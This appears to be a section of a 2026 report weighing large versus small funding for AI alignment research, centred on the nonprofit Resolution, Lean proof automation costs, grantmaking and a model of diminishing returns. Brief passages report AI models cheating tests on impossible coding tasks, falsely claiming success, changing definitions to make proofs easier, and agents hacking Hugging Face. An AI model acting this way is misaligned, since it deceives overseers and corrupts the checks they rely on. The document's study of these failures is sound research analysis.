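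The purpose of the access probably mattered most. Anthropic wants outsiders to check its claims about risk because it can't publish all the evidence. It had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic looks for evaluators who understand how tests can go wrong and who hold no equity in the company, because they give it credibility it can't produce alone. Researchers who want a restricted model for their own alignment programme offer a less immediate benefit, and the accord's pledge wasn't about them.

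### Why access for research is harder to get

An evaluator needs enough access to judge a model or a company. Alignment researchers may need to run thousands of copies of a model for months on their own problems, or retrain it and see what changes. This work uses much more computing power than evaluation, and retraining a model requires deeper access than asking it questions.

Publication is another difference. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose how much they depended on evidence that readers could not see.

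A judgement can still be useful with this much redacted, though readers have to take more of it on trust. But another developer can't apply an alignment training technique if the important steps are blacked out. Redaction on this scale isn't inevitable. In the spring pilot, METR reported that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text.

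In a simpler kind of research access, a group uses a restricted model over the internet to write proofs and code, and never touches its inner workings. The developer would not need to offer desks in its offices, and the group's own security would matter a great deal. The founders' argument is most plausible for this kind of access, but the agreements with evaluators are not evidence for or against it in this case.

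### A theorem for $135,000

Resolution has already run one large project in research automation. In September 2026 its AI agents wrote a computer-checked proof of Heisuke Hironaka's theorem on the resolution of singularities, from which the organisation took its new name. Hironaka proved in 1964 that mathematicians can always smooth out shapes defined by polynomial equations, at least over familiar number systems such as the real or complex numbers.

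Hironaka's theorem matters to singular learning theory because the best settings of a neural network often form a shape with crossings. Take a toy model with two adjustable numbers, a and b, each between 0 and 1. Its output is a × b, and the correct output is 0. The model is perfect whenever a = 0 or b = 0, and these two lines cross at a corner. Its output is below 0.01 for about 5.6% of all possible settings, compared with 1% for a model whose output is just a. According to the theory, learning favours regions like this, where more of the settings are nearly correct, so theorists want to measure them. The theorem lets them rewrite much more complicated shapes in terms of simple products such as a × b, which they can measure.

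The agents wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a small, trusted program checks every step. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, quotes Resolution's account of the process, *Formalizing Hironaka's Resolution of Singularities*. A researcher first worked with agents on two plans, one short enough for people to follow and the other a 112-page document that broke the existing literature into small steps. The researcher then put one agent in charge, which started others to work out the mathematics, write the Lean code and check that the work stayed on track. They needed little beyond the plan and some skills that Resolution had distilled from earlier, similar projects.

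Clark and EconoTimes' *AI Agents Expand Research Roles as Mirendil Says a Researcher Directed Training* (2026) give these figures from Resolution:

- The main run lasted from 4 to 10 September, with a final audit on the 11th. Substantial tidying of the code followed.
- The agents read about 100 billion tokens, the small pieces of text by which developers charge for their models. About 90% of these were cheaper repeat readings of stored text. The agents wrote about 300 million tokens.
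- The tokens cost an estimated $135,000.
- The result was roughly 600,000 lines of Lean.
- A researcher intervened at about 30 points, or around four times a day.

The $135,000 excludes salaries and the earlier projects that supplied some of the agents' skills. Resolution said it had already used the new library to extend parts of singular learning theory, and that it hopes to use such results to shape how models learn. As EconoTimes noted, Resolution did not report a test showing that any model had become safer. Mathematicians had accepted Hironaka's theorem for decades, so a checked version adds little to their knowledge of it. The benefit would come later, if agents can build new learning theory on it and have each step checked as they go.

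### Whether low prices help small groups

A few years ago, formalising a major proof took years of human effort. Asher (2026) recalls in *Formalize everything, now!* that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard received a five-year grant of about £934,000 to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and the aim was only to reduce it to results known in the 1980s. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, Claude agents formalised the complete proof in 11 days. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company Axiom Math formalised the complete proof of the classification of finite simple groups, an enormous catalogue of the building blocks of symmetry. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematical Research* describes two much smaller projects from the spring, one on the physics of charged particles and the other on a standard result in geometry.

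| Project | Time | Lines of Lean | Stated cost of AI use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Charged particles | 10 days | 10,445 | About $6,300 |
| Geometry result | 35 days | 5,061 | About $15,000 |
| Hironaka's theorem (Resolution) | About a week | About 600,000 | About $135,000 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem (Anthropic) | 11 days | 13 million | – |
| Finite simple groups (Axiom) | 24 days | About 43.1 million | – |

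Resolution paid about 23 cents per line of code, while the two small projects paid about 60 cents and three dollars. Better models, rather than Resolution's size, may account for most of the difference, because the small projects ran months earlier. Lines of code are also a poor measure of mathematics because agents can be wordy.

Small groups can afford some projects of this kind. A nonprofit with $2 million a year could pay Resolution's token bill with about 7% of its budget. Individuals do serious work too. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) mentions a 16-year-old whose AI pipeline, run from a laptop, helped solve conjectures in combinatorics. *Resolutions* (Bhatt and Kollár, 2026) announced that in December an anonymous person sent Bhatt and Kollár about 4.5 million lines of Lean extending the resolution of singularities to number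 systems that Hironaka's theorem does not cover. The code took several days to compile on their computer. Nobody outside the project knows what it cost or who paid, so it doesn't prove that a lone amateur can do this, but no research organisation has claimed it.

Resolution itself may still have had fewer than 40 staff at the time, the threshold for a large organisation in this report. It was approaching 30 in its first couple of months, according to *Open Thread 445*.

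Large budgets matter more for the most ambitious projects, and for running many at once. noze's *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work* describes the AI run that settled the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The run used around 10,000 agents at a time and about 130 billion output tokens, more than 400 times as many as the Hironaka project. At an assumed $15 per million tokens, the output alone would cost almost $2 million. Failed projects also add to the total cost. If a nonprofit ran twenty projects at $135,000 each and two turned out useful, it would have spent $2.7 million, more than the whole budget of the small group above.

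Tokens, however, are a variable cost. Each new project needs its own, so they belong in v, and putting teams under one management does not make them cheaper. Teams can share the engineering around the models. Suppose a good set of tools takes $1.2 million a year to build and maintain, and each team runs four projects a year at $135,000 each. A team on its own pays $1.74 million, while eight teams sharing the tools pay $0.69 million each. If better models and free software cut the engineering bill to $0.2 million, a team pays $0.74 million on its own and about $0.57 million when sharing, so most of the advantage of sharing disappears.

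The Hironaka project suggests that this may already be happening, since the agents needed little beyond a good plan. Automation seems to reduce the need for people faster than the need for money. EconoTimes reported that one researcher at the start-up Mirendil built a coding model in three and a half months, with agents writing more than 99% of the code. The computing still cost up to $10 million. A small group with a rich donor could do such a project, while a large organisation with no computing budget could not. Resolution's grant, which pays for computing as well as staff, may therefore help it more than its headcount does.

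### Errors that are hard to catch

Most alignment research has no equivalent of a proof checker, which can reject false proofs. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), published a month before Resolution's launch, describes how automated research could go badly wrong even if the AI agents doing it were not trying to deceive anyone. Irving and Pfau, two of Resolution's founders, co-wrote the paper, which makes a case against relying on their own plan.

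Bowkis and colleagues consider a programme in which today's AI agents help people study the next, more capable model. The programme ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely the new model is to be secretly pursuing its own aims. If the risk looks low enough, the developer puts the model to work, and the model then helps assess its successor.

Some of the tasks along the way are "crisp", meaning that experts can agree on whether the answer is right. Writing a proof or the code for an experiment is usually crisp. Others are "fuzzy", such as deciding how much a test of honesty in a small model tells developers about a much larger one. The dangerous tasks are fuzzy ones on which human judgement is also systematically wrong, because people will then approve bad answers, and training on their approval will produce more of them. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why mistakes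 in AI research may be harder to find than mistakes in human research:

1. Training rewards work that looks right to reviewers, so the errors that remain tend to be those reviewers miss.
2. Agents make mistakes people would not think to look for. One might name a file in a way that reveals to the tested model that it is in a test.
3. Agents with the same training and the same underlying network tend to make the same mistakes.
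4. Agents produce so much research that reviewers may have to hurry, and links between the results become hard to trace.
5. A solution for superintelligence might rest on an argument that no human can follow.

Shared mistakes can ruin an assessment even if every paper in it reports its own results correctly. Suppose ten studies each have a 30% chance of failing to notice that a model is dangerous. If their failures are independent, the chance that all ten miss the danger is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. Now suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models form their character. If the theory has a 10% chance of being false, and every study misses the danger when it is false, the chance that all ten miss it is at least 10%. These numbers are invented, but Bowkis and colleagues use a similar example of ten papers that share a hidden assumption.

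Scientists in other fields often recover from such errors because later experiments expose them. Alignment researchers may not get the chance if an error leads someone to release a dangerous superintelligence. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 already tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. People can still catch many such errors, but the paper is concerned with tasks where they can't.

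Automated research has succeeded on some problems that are easier to measure. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers ten kinds of failure that public benchmarks or automatic auditing tools can detect. It warns that the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, and it does not test whether the improvements last through a long period of further training on other tasks.

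The proof checker Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement means what the researcher intended. *Formalizing mathematical AI safety research in Lean*, a small project seeking funds, reports that Claude Code occasionally changed a definition to make a theorem easier to prove. A specialist in pure mathematics may spot such a change, but alignment researchers still disagree about how to define honesty. Someone also has to decide whether a theorem about a simplified learner applies to a real one.

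A large organisation could afford more protection against these problems than a group of five. Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise in which one team uses agents to plant errors in a collection of research papers and another team uses its own agents to help find them. They also suggest giving agents the notes from completed projects to see whether the agents reach the known result, and training agents to condense a large body of research into a few results that people can check properly. Each of these needs staff who are not busy with their own research. The cost is also largely fixed, because every division can use what one team learns about which errors slip through.

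Resolution plans to check models' work with models from another developer and to test ideas with both proofs and experiments, which should screen out different kinds of false progress. These checks don't solve the underlying problem, and the founders say they aren't confident that automation will work in time.

A large organisation can also end up checking a smaller share of its work if it increases spending on tokens faster than it hires reviewers. Suppose eight people can each carefully check two results a week. If the agents produce 20 results a week, the reviewers can check 80%. If the organisation uses five times as many tokens and the agents produce 100 results a week, the same reviewers can check 16%. A small group that produces less may know its own work better.

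### Sharing services without merging

Since the formula does not depend on who employs the teams, small groups might share the expensive services and stay independent in everything else.

They have done this most successfully with software. Lean began as a tiny project, and for several years only one person besides its creator, Leonardo de Moura, added code to it, according to Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). In 2021 a donor gave Carnegie Mellon University $20 million for a centre focused on Lean, and Convergent Research, a nonprofit incubator, approached de Moura about giving Lean its own organisation. That organisation now maintains Lean for everyone. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive 10M from XTX Markets founder Alex Gerko* describes further support for it and for Mathlib, the main community library of Lean proofs.

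Resolution, Anthropic and Axiom all built on Lean without merging with anyone. Large groups also use tools from small ones. Anthropic based its software for the Fermat project on a platform from a research group at Columbia University. In *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, Axiom released some 16 million lines of modern geometry that any researcher or AI agent can import into a new proof.

Shared software still needs maintainers. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support a large, coordinated effort but fear that a rushed one would waste resources and probably do lasting damage. Asher would rather press ahead now. For alignment, Avigad and colleagues have the stronger argument, because every group that used a library full of badly chosen definitions would inherit its mistakes. A small group has little reason to pay maintainers when it can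 use the library for free, so a donor or a large organisation has to pay them. Resolution says it will put some money into shared infrastructure.

Pooled computing saves money when groups need their machines at different times. Suppose each of eight groups independently has a one-in-four chance each month of needing 100 graphics processors, and otherwise needs none. They would need 800 in total if each group bought its own, but a shared pool of 400 would be enough in about 97% of months. However, groups can already rent processors by the hour from cloud companies, which pool demand from thousands of customers. Model tokens are also sold by use, so buying them jointly would bring a bulk discount at most. A pool is worthwhile mainly where groups can't rent what they need, or where a donor wants to give computing to many groups without judging a separate application each time.

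A joint security provider would address the founders' argument about restricted models more directly. A separate nonprofit could run a secure office and network, vet the researchers who use it, and sign one agreement with a developer on behalf of eight groups. Statistical agencies similarly let academics from many universities analyse confidential records on the agencies' own machines. Each group would pay about what a division of a merged organisation pays. The provider would need the power to shut out a careless group, because one leak could end access for all eight. A developer might also prefer to deal with a single employer that can discipline its staff, and a new provider would have no track record. Alternatively, developers could host more outsiders, as Anthropic does with METR, though the outsiders would then depend on the company for their workspace and might find it harder to criticise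 it.

*Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up* proposes sharing more than a single service. Big science is research that needs expensive shared facilities. Governments sometimes organise it from above around one narrow goal, as in the Manhattan Project. It can also begin with scientists who pool resources because no group could pay alone, as with large telescopes and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The essay favours this second route for AI safety. Basic scientists, applied scientists and policymakers would start with small collaborations, link these into larger ones, and eventually ask governments for common facilities. Researchers would share infrastructure and a broad aim but keep their different methods.

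This would preserve more independence than a merger and could bring in many scientists who would never join an alignment nonprofit. But it would require a great deal of diplomacy. According to the essay, universities are unlikely at present to mobilise across disciplines, and governments will probably organise big science from above, if it happens at all. Shared projects can also fail when others compete for the same money. In the 1990s, physicists from another field told the US Congress that a planned particle collider would take funds from their work, and the government cancelled it.

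If superintelligence is two or three years away, a plan that starts with small collaborations and ends with government laboratories will probably come too late. Resolution, by contrast, finished the Hironaka project about three months after its launch. Shared software can keep up with that pace because much of it already exists. A security provider would have to be built from scratch, and it would first need to find a developer willing to sign an agreement.

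## Raising money and dividing it

A donor with $160 million for alignment research can give it all to one organisation, or look for sixteen that could each use $10 million. Making a single grant is much less work. Whether it also pays for more research depends on how quickly one organisation runs out of good uses for money, and on how much each organisation must spend before its research can begin.

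### Why one large request is easier to fund

A foundation's grantmakers find projects, question applicants and their former colleagues, and recommend which projects to support. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that AI safety has only 30 to 60 grantmakers worldwide, but called this a low-confidence estimate that took 20 minutes. If they direct $1 billion a year between them, each is responsible for $17 million to $33 million on average. Hazell had spent two and a half years at Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field. Proposals there that seemed good enough to fund regularly failed or sat in the queue, mostly because nobody had time to assess them properly.

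One large applicant takes up less of a grantmaker's time than many small ones. If each assessment takes six weeks, sixteen applicants need 96 weeks of work, while one needs six. A careful funder would look harder at a request for $160 million, but even an assessment four times as long would take 24 weeks, a quarter of the time needed for sixteen. After making the grant, the funder has only one budget to follow. The organisation's managers can also move money within that budget, so if a project fails after six months, the researchers can start another without a new application.

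Small groups often approach several funders at once, and the funders may wait for one another. Someone from the donation platform Manifund, commenting on an essay by Carol on the Effective Altruism Forum, called this "funder chicken". Each funder asks why the others aren't paying, and weeks or months go by.

Very large sums make the problem worse. Funders would need 500 recipients to spend $1 billion a year in grants of $2 million, but only about seventy organisations did technical safety work in 2025.

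Assessment is getting faster, though. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. He is setting up an institute to interest top mathematicians in AI safety. At 12 days each, sixteen decisions would take a little over six months one after another, and less if several grantmakers shared them.

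Strong applicants may be scarce, as well as people to assess them. Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Coefficient when it was still called Open Philanthropy, agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had held the work back. But when the team looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready for funding. A large organisation helps with the shortage of projects if it starts research that nobody would otherwise have proposed, but much less if it hires people who were already doing similar work elsewhere.

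Funding one large institution also puts more money at risk in a single assessment. If a funder splits $160 million equally among sixteen groups and misjudges one, it may waste $10 million. If it gives the full amount to one institution and misjudges it, it may waste all $160 million.

### Resolution's grant

Coefficient confirmed Resolution's grant six weeks after their first conversation. It is Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far. According to Resolution, $108 million of it is a base, and the other $52 million depends on successful hiring and computing needs. The base alone falls within the $100 million to $150 million that the founders set out to raise.

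Dividing the money by the 40 to 80 posts they planned gives a sense of scale:

| | Per post, 40 posts | Per post, 80 posts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base of $108 million | $2.7 million | $1.35 million |
| Full $160 million | $4 million | $2 million |

The grant pays for salaries, AI tokens, graphics processors, operations and a small budget for other organisations. Resolution has not announced how many years it should last, so none of these figures is a salary or an annual cost. If the grant supported 60 people for three years, it would provide about $890,000 per person per year for all expenses.

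The conditional part protects Coefficient from paying for posts that Resolution can't fill. Hazell describes such milestones as an ordinary tool for grantmakers. They can also give an organisation a reason to lower its hiring standards, if it needs new staff to unlock its next $52 million. That risk depends largely on whether Coefficient only counts the people hired or also assesses their quality.

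Coefficient is Resolution's only funder to start with, so Resolution could be forced to shrink if that one foundation changed its mind. Resolution hopes to raise larger amounts from several sources once it has shown some success with partly automated research. FAR.AI is better protected because it already has several funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the nonprofit's principal supporters.

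Splitting the $160 million among sixteen groups would make the loss of Coefficient's funding easier to survive, although the field would depend on that funding just as much. A group that spends $2 million a year might persuade a few smaller donors to replace Coefficient. If Resolution spends $50 million a year, few donors could replace Coefficient, and they would need time to assess Resolution.

### Passing money on

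Resolution plans to regrant part of its base funding, passing it on to other organisations to support good alignment research elsewhere and contribute to the shared infrastructure it depends on. Regranting lets the original funder make one large grant and leave the smaller funding decisions to an organisation closer to the work.

Coefficient does this on a much larger scale in global health. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) announced that $2 billion of the money would go to GiveWell, a charity evaluator, to make its own malaria grants. Coefficient had previously made such grants itself on GiveWell's advice. Coefficient is also looking for new regrantors. *Request for Proposals* (Budiman, 2026) invited applications from funds that might eventually spend more than $100 million of other donors' money, and offered $200,000 to $10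 million for the earliest stage.

When a funder gives money to a regrantor to distribute, the regrantor has to assess the candidates. The *FAR.AI Grant Program*, which had $12 million from Open Philanthropy to pass on, would consider only researchers nominated by trusted experts, because FAR.AI had too little capacity to evaluate others. In the discussion of Carol's essay, a grantmaker at Longview Philanthropy wrote that regrantors usually fail by spending too little, and guessed that regranting well takes at least a fifth of a person's working time. The people with the best judgement tend to be successful researchers or managers, who can't easily spare a day a week.

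Some of Resolution's founders have made grants before at the Alignment Project, which funds many small projects. AISI announced the Alignment Project's first 60 awards when total support stood at £27 million. According to OpenAI, which contributed about £5.6 million, projects typically get between £50,000 and £1 million. So Resolution should know how to assess small alignment projects. But a research organisation that gives out money has a conflict of interest, because some applicants will compete with it for staff or argue that its methods are wrong. A small grant budget limits the harm, but it also means Resolution can do less to offset the concentration of money in its own hands.

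### Money granted and money forecast

Coefficient committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. If it does, Resolution's grant will be at most about 16% of that year's total.

Existing organisations have also received large sums. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reported that Redwood Research, which had about ten staff in 2025, got $36 million that November. Coefficient's grantmakers have since recommended more than $70 million over two years so that Redwood can grow. They also recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress. Coefficient encouraged many of its grantees to propose bigger plans. Evidently, a small group can get funding to become large without first merging with another.

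Coefficient is also looking for founders. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* is a public call for new AI safety initiatives, with talent scouts and a bounty for people who refer a successful founder. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out three sizes of funding:

- $200,000 to $2 million to develop an idea and a team over 9 to 18 months
- $2 million to $20 million to launch and expand an organisation over 18 to 36 months
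- $20 million to more than $200 million for exceptional founding teams, or for organisations with a strong record

Applicants whose work goes well can ask for the next size of grant before the first one runs out. The funder can therefore start sixteen groups cheaply and enlarge the three or four that do best, a middle course between one $160 million grant and many permanent small ones. This takes time. Coefficient also advises some founders to start a team inside an existing organisation rather than a new organisation, where economies of scale or scarce resources make that sensible.

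Other money is less certain to go to alignment research. The OpenAI Foundation has three programmes. One, AI Resilience, supports technical ways to reduce AI's risks, and the other two cover medicine and civil society. Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, joined the foundation's board in September. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million for 163 American nonprofits, an average of about $307,000 each, for community services, the arts and local journalism. The foundation has named the recipients, and none of the money was for alignment research.

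Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. The company has pledged 5% of its shares, which would be worth about $75 billion at that valuation, to a public benefit fund. Bradley Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, reported that Anthropic expects to keep much of its own safety research inside the company and wants the fund to enable other kinds of giving. The company named AI's effects on jobs as one area the fund might address. Alignment nonprofits may therefore see little of the money.

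The seven co-founders have separately pledged 80% of their wealth. In March, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* put these pledges at about $38 billion, assuming that each founder owned 1.8% of a company worth $380 billion. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the same holdings would make the pledges worth about $150 billion. Their value on paper nearly quadrupled in eight months and could fall as quickly.

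Estimates of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth vary too. In *The third wave of American philanthropy*, Ransohoff (2026) valued its 26% stake in OpenAI at about $220 billion in May, while Olson put it at about $130 billion in October. These estimates imply that OpenAI was worth roughly $850 billion and $500 billion, respectively.

Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that the new wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American giving. This figure follows from Ransohoff's estimate of $370 billion in new charitable assets, assuming both companies list their shares and donors spend 10% of the assets each year. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* gives a range of $37 billion to $100 billion. Both forecasts cover giving to every cause. If 2% of $40 billion went to AI safety, the field would gain $800 million a year, somewhat less than Coefficient alone expects to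 commit in 2026.

| Money | Amount | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resolution's base | $108 million | Granted |
| Rest of Resolution's grant | $52 million | Conditional |
| Coefficient's AI safety commitments in 2026 | Over $1 billion | Expected by the end of the year |
| OpenAI Foundation's grants to 163 nonprofits | $50 million | Granted, for other purposes |
| Anthropic's public benefit fund | About $75 billion | Pledged in shares |
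| New giving from AI wealth | About $40 billion a year | Forecast, for all causes |

Coefficient argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money now is worth more to them than money in two years. This is a good reason to build capacity before the wave of funding arrives, but a weaker one for taking on long commitments that only that funding could pay for.

### When AI wealth pays for scrutiny

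In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and OpenAI brought in Redwood to help analyse the incident. Donations paid for much of Redwood's ability to do that work. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) argued that independent scrutiny is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", so its budget will rise and fall with the valuations of the companies it examines.

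The simplest way this could go wrong is a crash at the leading AI companies. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely these companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One respondent reported Claude's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher. Chen also suspects that established funders, including Dustin Moskovitz, have a lot of money invested in AI. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook, and his and Cari Tuna's fortune has supplied most of the money Coefficient has given away.

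Having several donors protects a nonprofit less if they all own similar stocks. Suppose four donors each pay a quarter of the budget, and each has a 10% chance of withdrawing. If those chances are independent, the chance that all four withdraw is one in ten thousand. If the same market crash would cause every withdrawal, the chance is one in ten. The nonprofit could protect itself by keeping a year's spending in cash or by finding donors whose wealth comes from other sources.

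Another of Chen's respondents suggested that a crash might matter less than it appears, because funding would be worth much less after one. AI development would probably slow down, leaving more time for alignment. But researchers would still need salaries during those extra years, and teams that had broken up would be hard to put back together.

Donors' interests could also influence research while share prices are high. If a donor has pledged $5 billion in one company's shares and a nonprofit publishes a finding that lowers the share price by 10%, the donor has $500 million less to give. The nonprofit's staff can understand this without anyone threatening them. The danger is clearest for organisations that judge a company's safety, but it also applies to theorists who might prove that a company's preferred training method can't work.

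METR refuses money from AI companies, their executives and people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. It told Transformer that it usually applies even tighter rules. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. Coefficient Giving owns some AI investments, but the Against Malaria Foundation announced in *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* that it will receive future equity from them. This should reduce any temptation for Coefficient to protect their value.

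Transformer reports that when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, nonprofits lost promised grants from its foundation that they had relied on. Some recipients also faced demands to return money. Jeff Kaufman, who works at a biosecurity nonprofit, expects donations from Anthropic's employees to be safer because the employees earned their shares legitimately, so a fall in the share price should not lead to such demands. But a nonprofit that hires staff on the strength of pledges would still be repeating part of the earlier mistake, because the money might not arrive.

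### Selling shares instead of asking for grants

A company can raise money by selling equity, a share of its ownership that gives investors a claim on future profits and usually some votes. A nonprofit has no owners and can't distribute its profits, so it has no equity to sell. It can borrow and charge for services, but a nonprofit that needs $160 million before it has anything to charge for must rely mainly on donors.

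Carol argues that more AI safety founders should consider starting companies. A company can raise money without waiting for one of the field's few grantmakers, and can reinvest its revenue. Customers also show quickly whether they want a product, whereas a nonprofit may wait 3 to 12 months between fundraising rounds. Apollo Research and Elicit, which makes AI tools for researchers, both began as nonprofits and later spun off companies, partly to grow.

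The main financial loss when a nonprofit becomes a company is the tax deduction for its donors. A donor who pays 37% income tax can give $1 million of earnings to a nonprofit, but would have only $630,000 after tax to give to a company, so the nonprofit gets 59% more. Carol thinks growth could outweigh this. If becoming a company gives an organisation a 10% chance of growing to ten times its size and otherwise changes nothing, its expected size rises by 90%.

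That calculation works for an organisation with something to sell. Resolution wants to publish its theorems openly, and any developer could then use them without paying. The customers most able to pay for private alignment research are the companies that build the strongest models, so a commercial Resolution might come to depend on the firms its founders wanted to be independent of. It could sell software for checking proofs or supervising agents, but its engineers might then spend their time on whatever customers wanted most.

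One possible compromise is a public benefit corporation, a company, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Carol concedes that the law does little to ensure that such companies put the public first. Coefficient is willing to fund them, although it expects the process to take longer. It does not expect to fund other kinds of company. The growth of philanthropy, however, weakens the case for selling shares. The grantmaker from Longview replied to Carol that the coming years may be the easiest time in history to found an ambitious nonprofit.

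### What studies of research grants have found

Researchers have compared large and small grants in other sciences for many years. In *Big Science vs. Little Science*, Fortin and Currie (2013) studied Canadian university researchers in three disciplines who had grants from the same federal council. They compared each researcher's funding with measures of success over four years: number of papers, total citations, citations of their most cited paper, and number of highly cited papers. Researchers with more money did only slightly better, and those with twice the money generally had less than twice the success. Researchers who also had grants from Canada's health research council were no more productive than those who didn't. Researchers whose funding increased did not reliably do better afterwards.

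Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues (2016), in *Concentration of Research Funding Leads to Decreasing Marginal Returns*, compared funding from 1998 to 2012 with publications from 2000 to 2013 for a much larger group, 12,720 researchers in Quebec. Again, each additional dollar generally went with a smaller gain in papers and citations, and the best-funded researchers did not stand out on either measure.

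Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen (2020) reviewed the wider literature in *Concentration or Dispersal of Research Funding?* They screened 3,567 articles and examined 92 closely. Most of the arguments they found favoured spreading money more widely, and many of the empirical studies found that returns levelled off or diminished as grants grew.

None of this evidence comes from an experiment that assigned large and small grants at random. Committees usually give more to people they expect to do well, which should make large grants look better than they are, so the weak results are more striking. But some of those people may get more money because their research needs costly equipment, and they would then publish fewer papers per dollar even if they spent the money well.

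The studies also leave out most of what makes a new organisation expensive. A Canadian professor's university pays their salary and provides the building, so even a small grant can go almost entirely to research. A new nonprofit has to pay for both. The studies also looked at individual researchers with grants far smaller than $160 million, so a curve fitted to their results is not a reliable guide to how an organisation of 80 people will perform.

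Papers and citations are also a doubtful measure of alignment research. If the field needs one method that works, ten modest papers may be worth much less than one solution, and a solution might require several expensive pieces at once. In that case, a project with half the computing it needs could produce far less than half the benefit. The grant studies give donors a reason to doubt that larger is automatically better, but they don't settle whether some alignment projects have a minimum size.

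### Diminishing returns and fixed costs

A simple model shows how the two considerations pull against each other. Its numbers are assumptions, not estimates from the studies. Let U be an organisation's usable funding in millions of dollars, after it has paid its fixed costs, and let its research output be:

U^0.7

If research output grows as usable funding to the power of 0.7, doubling the funding multiplies output by 2^0.7, or about 1.62. The first $10 million buys more research than the next $10 million, perhaps because the best projects and people are funded first.

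Without fixed costs, one $160 million grant yields 160^0.7 = 34.9 units. Sixteen grants of $10 million yield 10^0.7 = 5.01 units each, or 80.2 in total, more than twice as much.

Now suppose every organisation first has to spend $8 million on fixed costs. The large one has $152 million left and yields 33.7 units. Each small one has $2 million left, and all sixteen together yield 26.0. The two arrangements yield the same amount when the fixed cost is about $7.1 million.

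A donor also has choices between these extremes, such as six grants of about $26.7 million:

| Fixed cost per organisation | One organisation | Six organisations | Sixteen organisations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 34.9 | 59.7 | 80.2 |
| $4 million | 34.3 | 53.3 | 56.1 |
| $8 million | 33.7 | 46.5 | 26.0 |

With a fixed cost of $8 million, six organisations produce the most under these assumptions, 38% more than one and 79% more than sixteen. In this model, high fixed costs are therefore a reason to avoid very small groups, but not to put all the money into one organisation.

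A fixed cost of $8 million, equal to two years of the security bill assumed earlier, is also a lot for a group with $10 million. A theory group that can work with public models would never pay it, and ARC and Timaeus have done research for years without such expenses. The bottom row applies mainly to research that needs restricted models or costly engineering, while the top row better fits a donor who wants more mathematicians thinking about alignment.

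If the exponent is 1, each additional dollar does as much as the last, and one organisation does better than several if there are any fixed costs. Above 1, each additional dollar does more than the last, as it might for a project that needs many pieces before any of them is useful.

### Why a federated organisation may fit neither case

The model gives the large organisation a single curve of diminishing returns, but Resolution has a federated structure, so each division may have its own curve. Suppose one organisation pays the $8 million fixed cost once and divides the remaining $152 million equally among five divisions. Each division gets $30.4 million, and together they yield 54.6 units. An undivided organisation with the same money would yield 33.7, and five separate organisations that each paid the fixed cost would yield 46.3.

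The federation does better than the five separate organisations because it pays the $8 million once instead of five times, saving $32 million. That advantage disappears if the federation's extra running costs, including meetings, common rules and disputes between divisions, reach $32 million.

Whether the divisions have separate curves depends on why returns diminish. If only a dozen people can usefully work on each idea, a new division with a new idea starts near the top of its own curve. If the organisation's leaders can supervise only so much research well, a fifth division takes their attention from the other four. And if the field is short of good researchers, the shortage will limit both the federation and the separate groups.

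A funder that gives Resolution one large grant avoids making sixteen assessments, but Resolution's leaders then have to compare fields such as learning theory and agent foundations to decide how much each division gets. They should understand the research better than a foundation does, and they can revise their decision every month. But they may favour the areas they know best, and a division whose proposal they reject can't easily take it to another donor while the division remains part of Resolution.

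## Diversity of approaches and shared mistakes

Nobody who divides money among alignment projects knows which methods will work, so Resolution's founders plan to try several at once. This works best if no single error can ruin them all.

### Ten bets and one shared mistake

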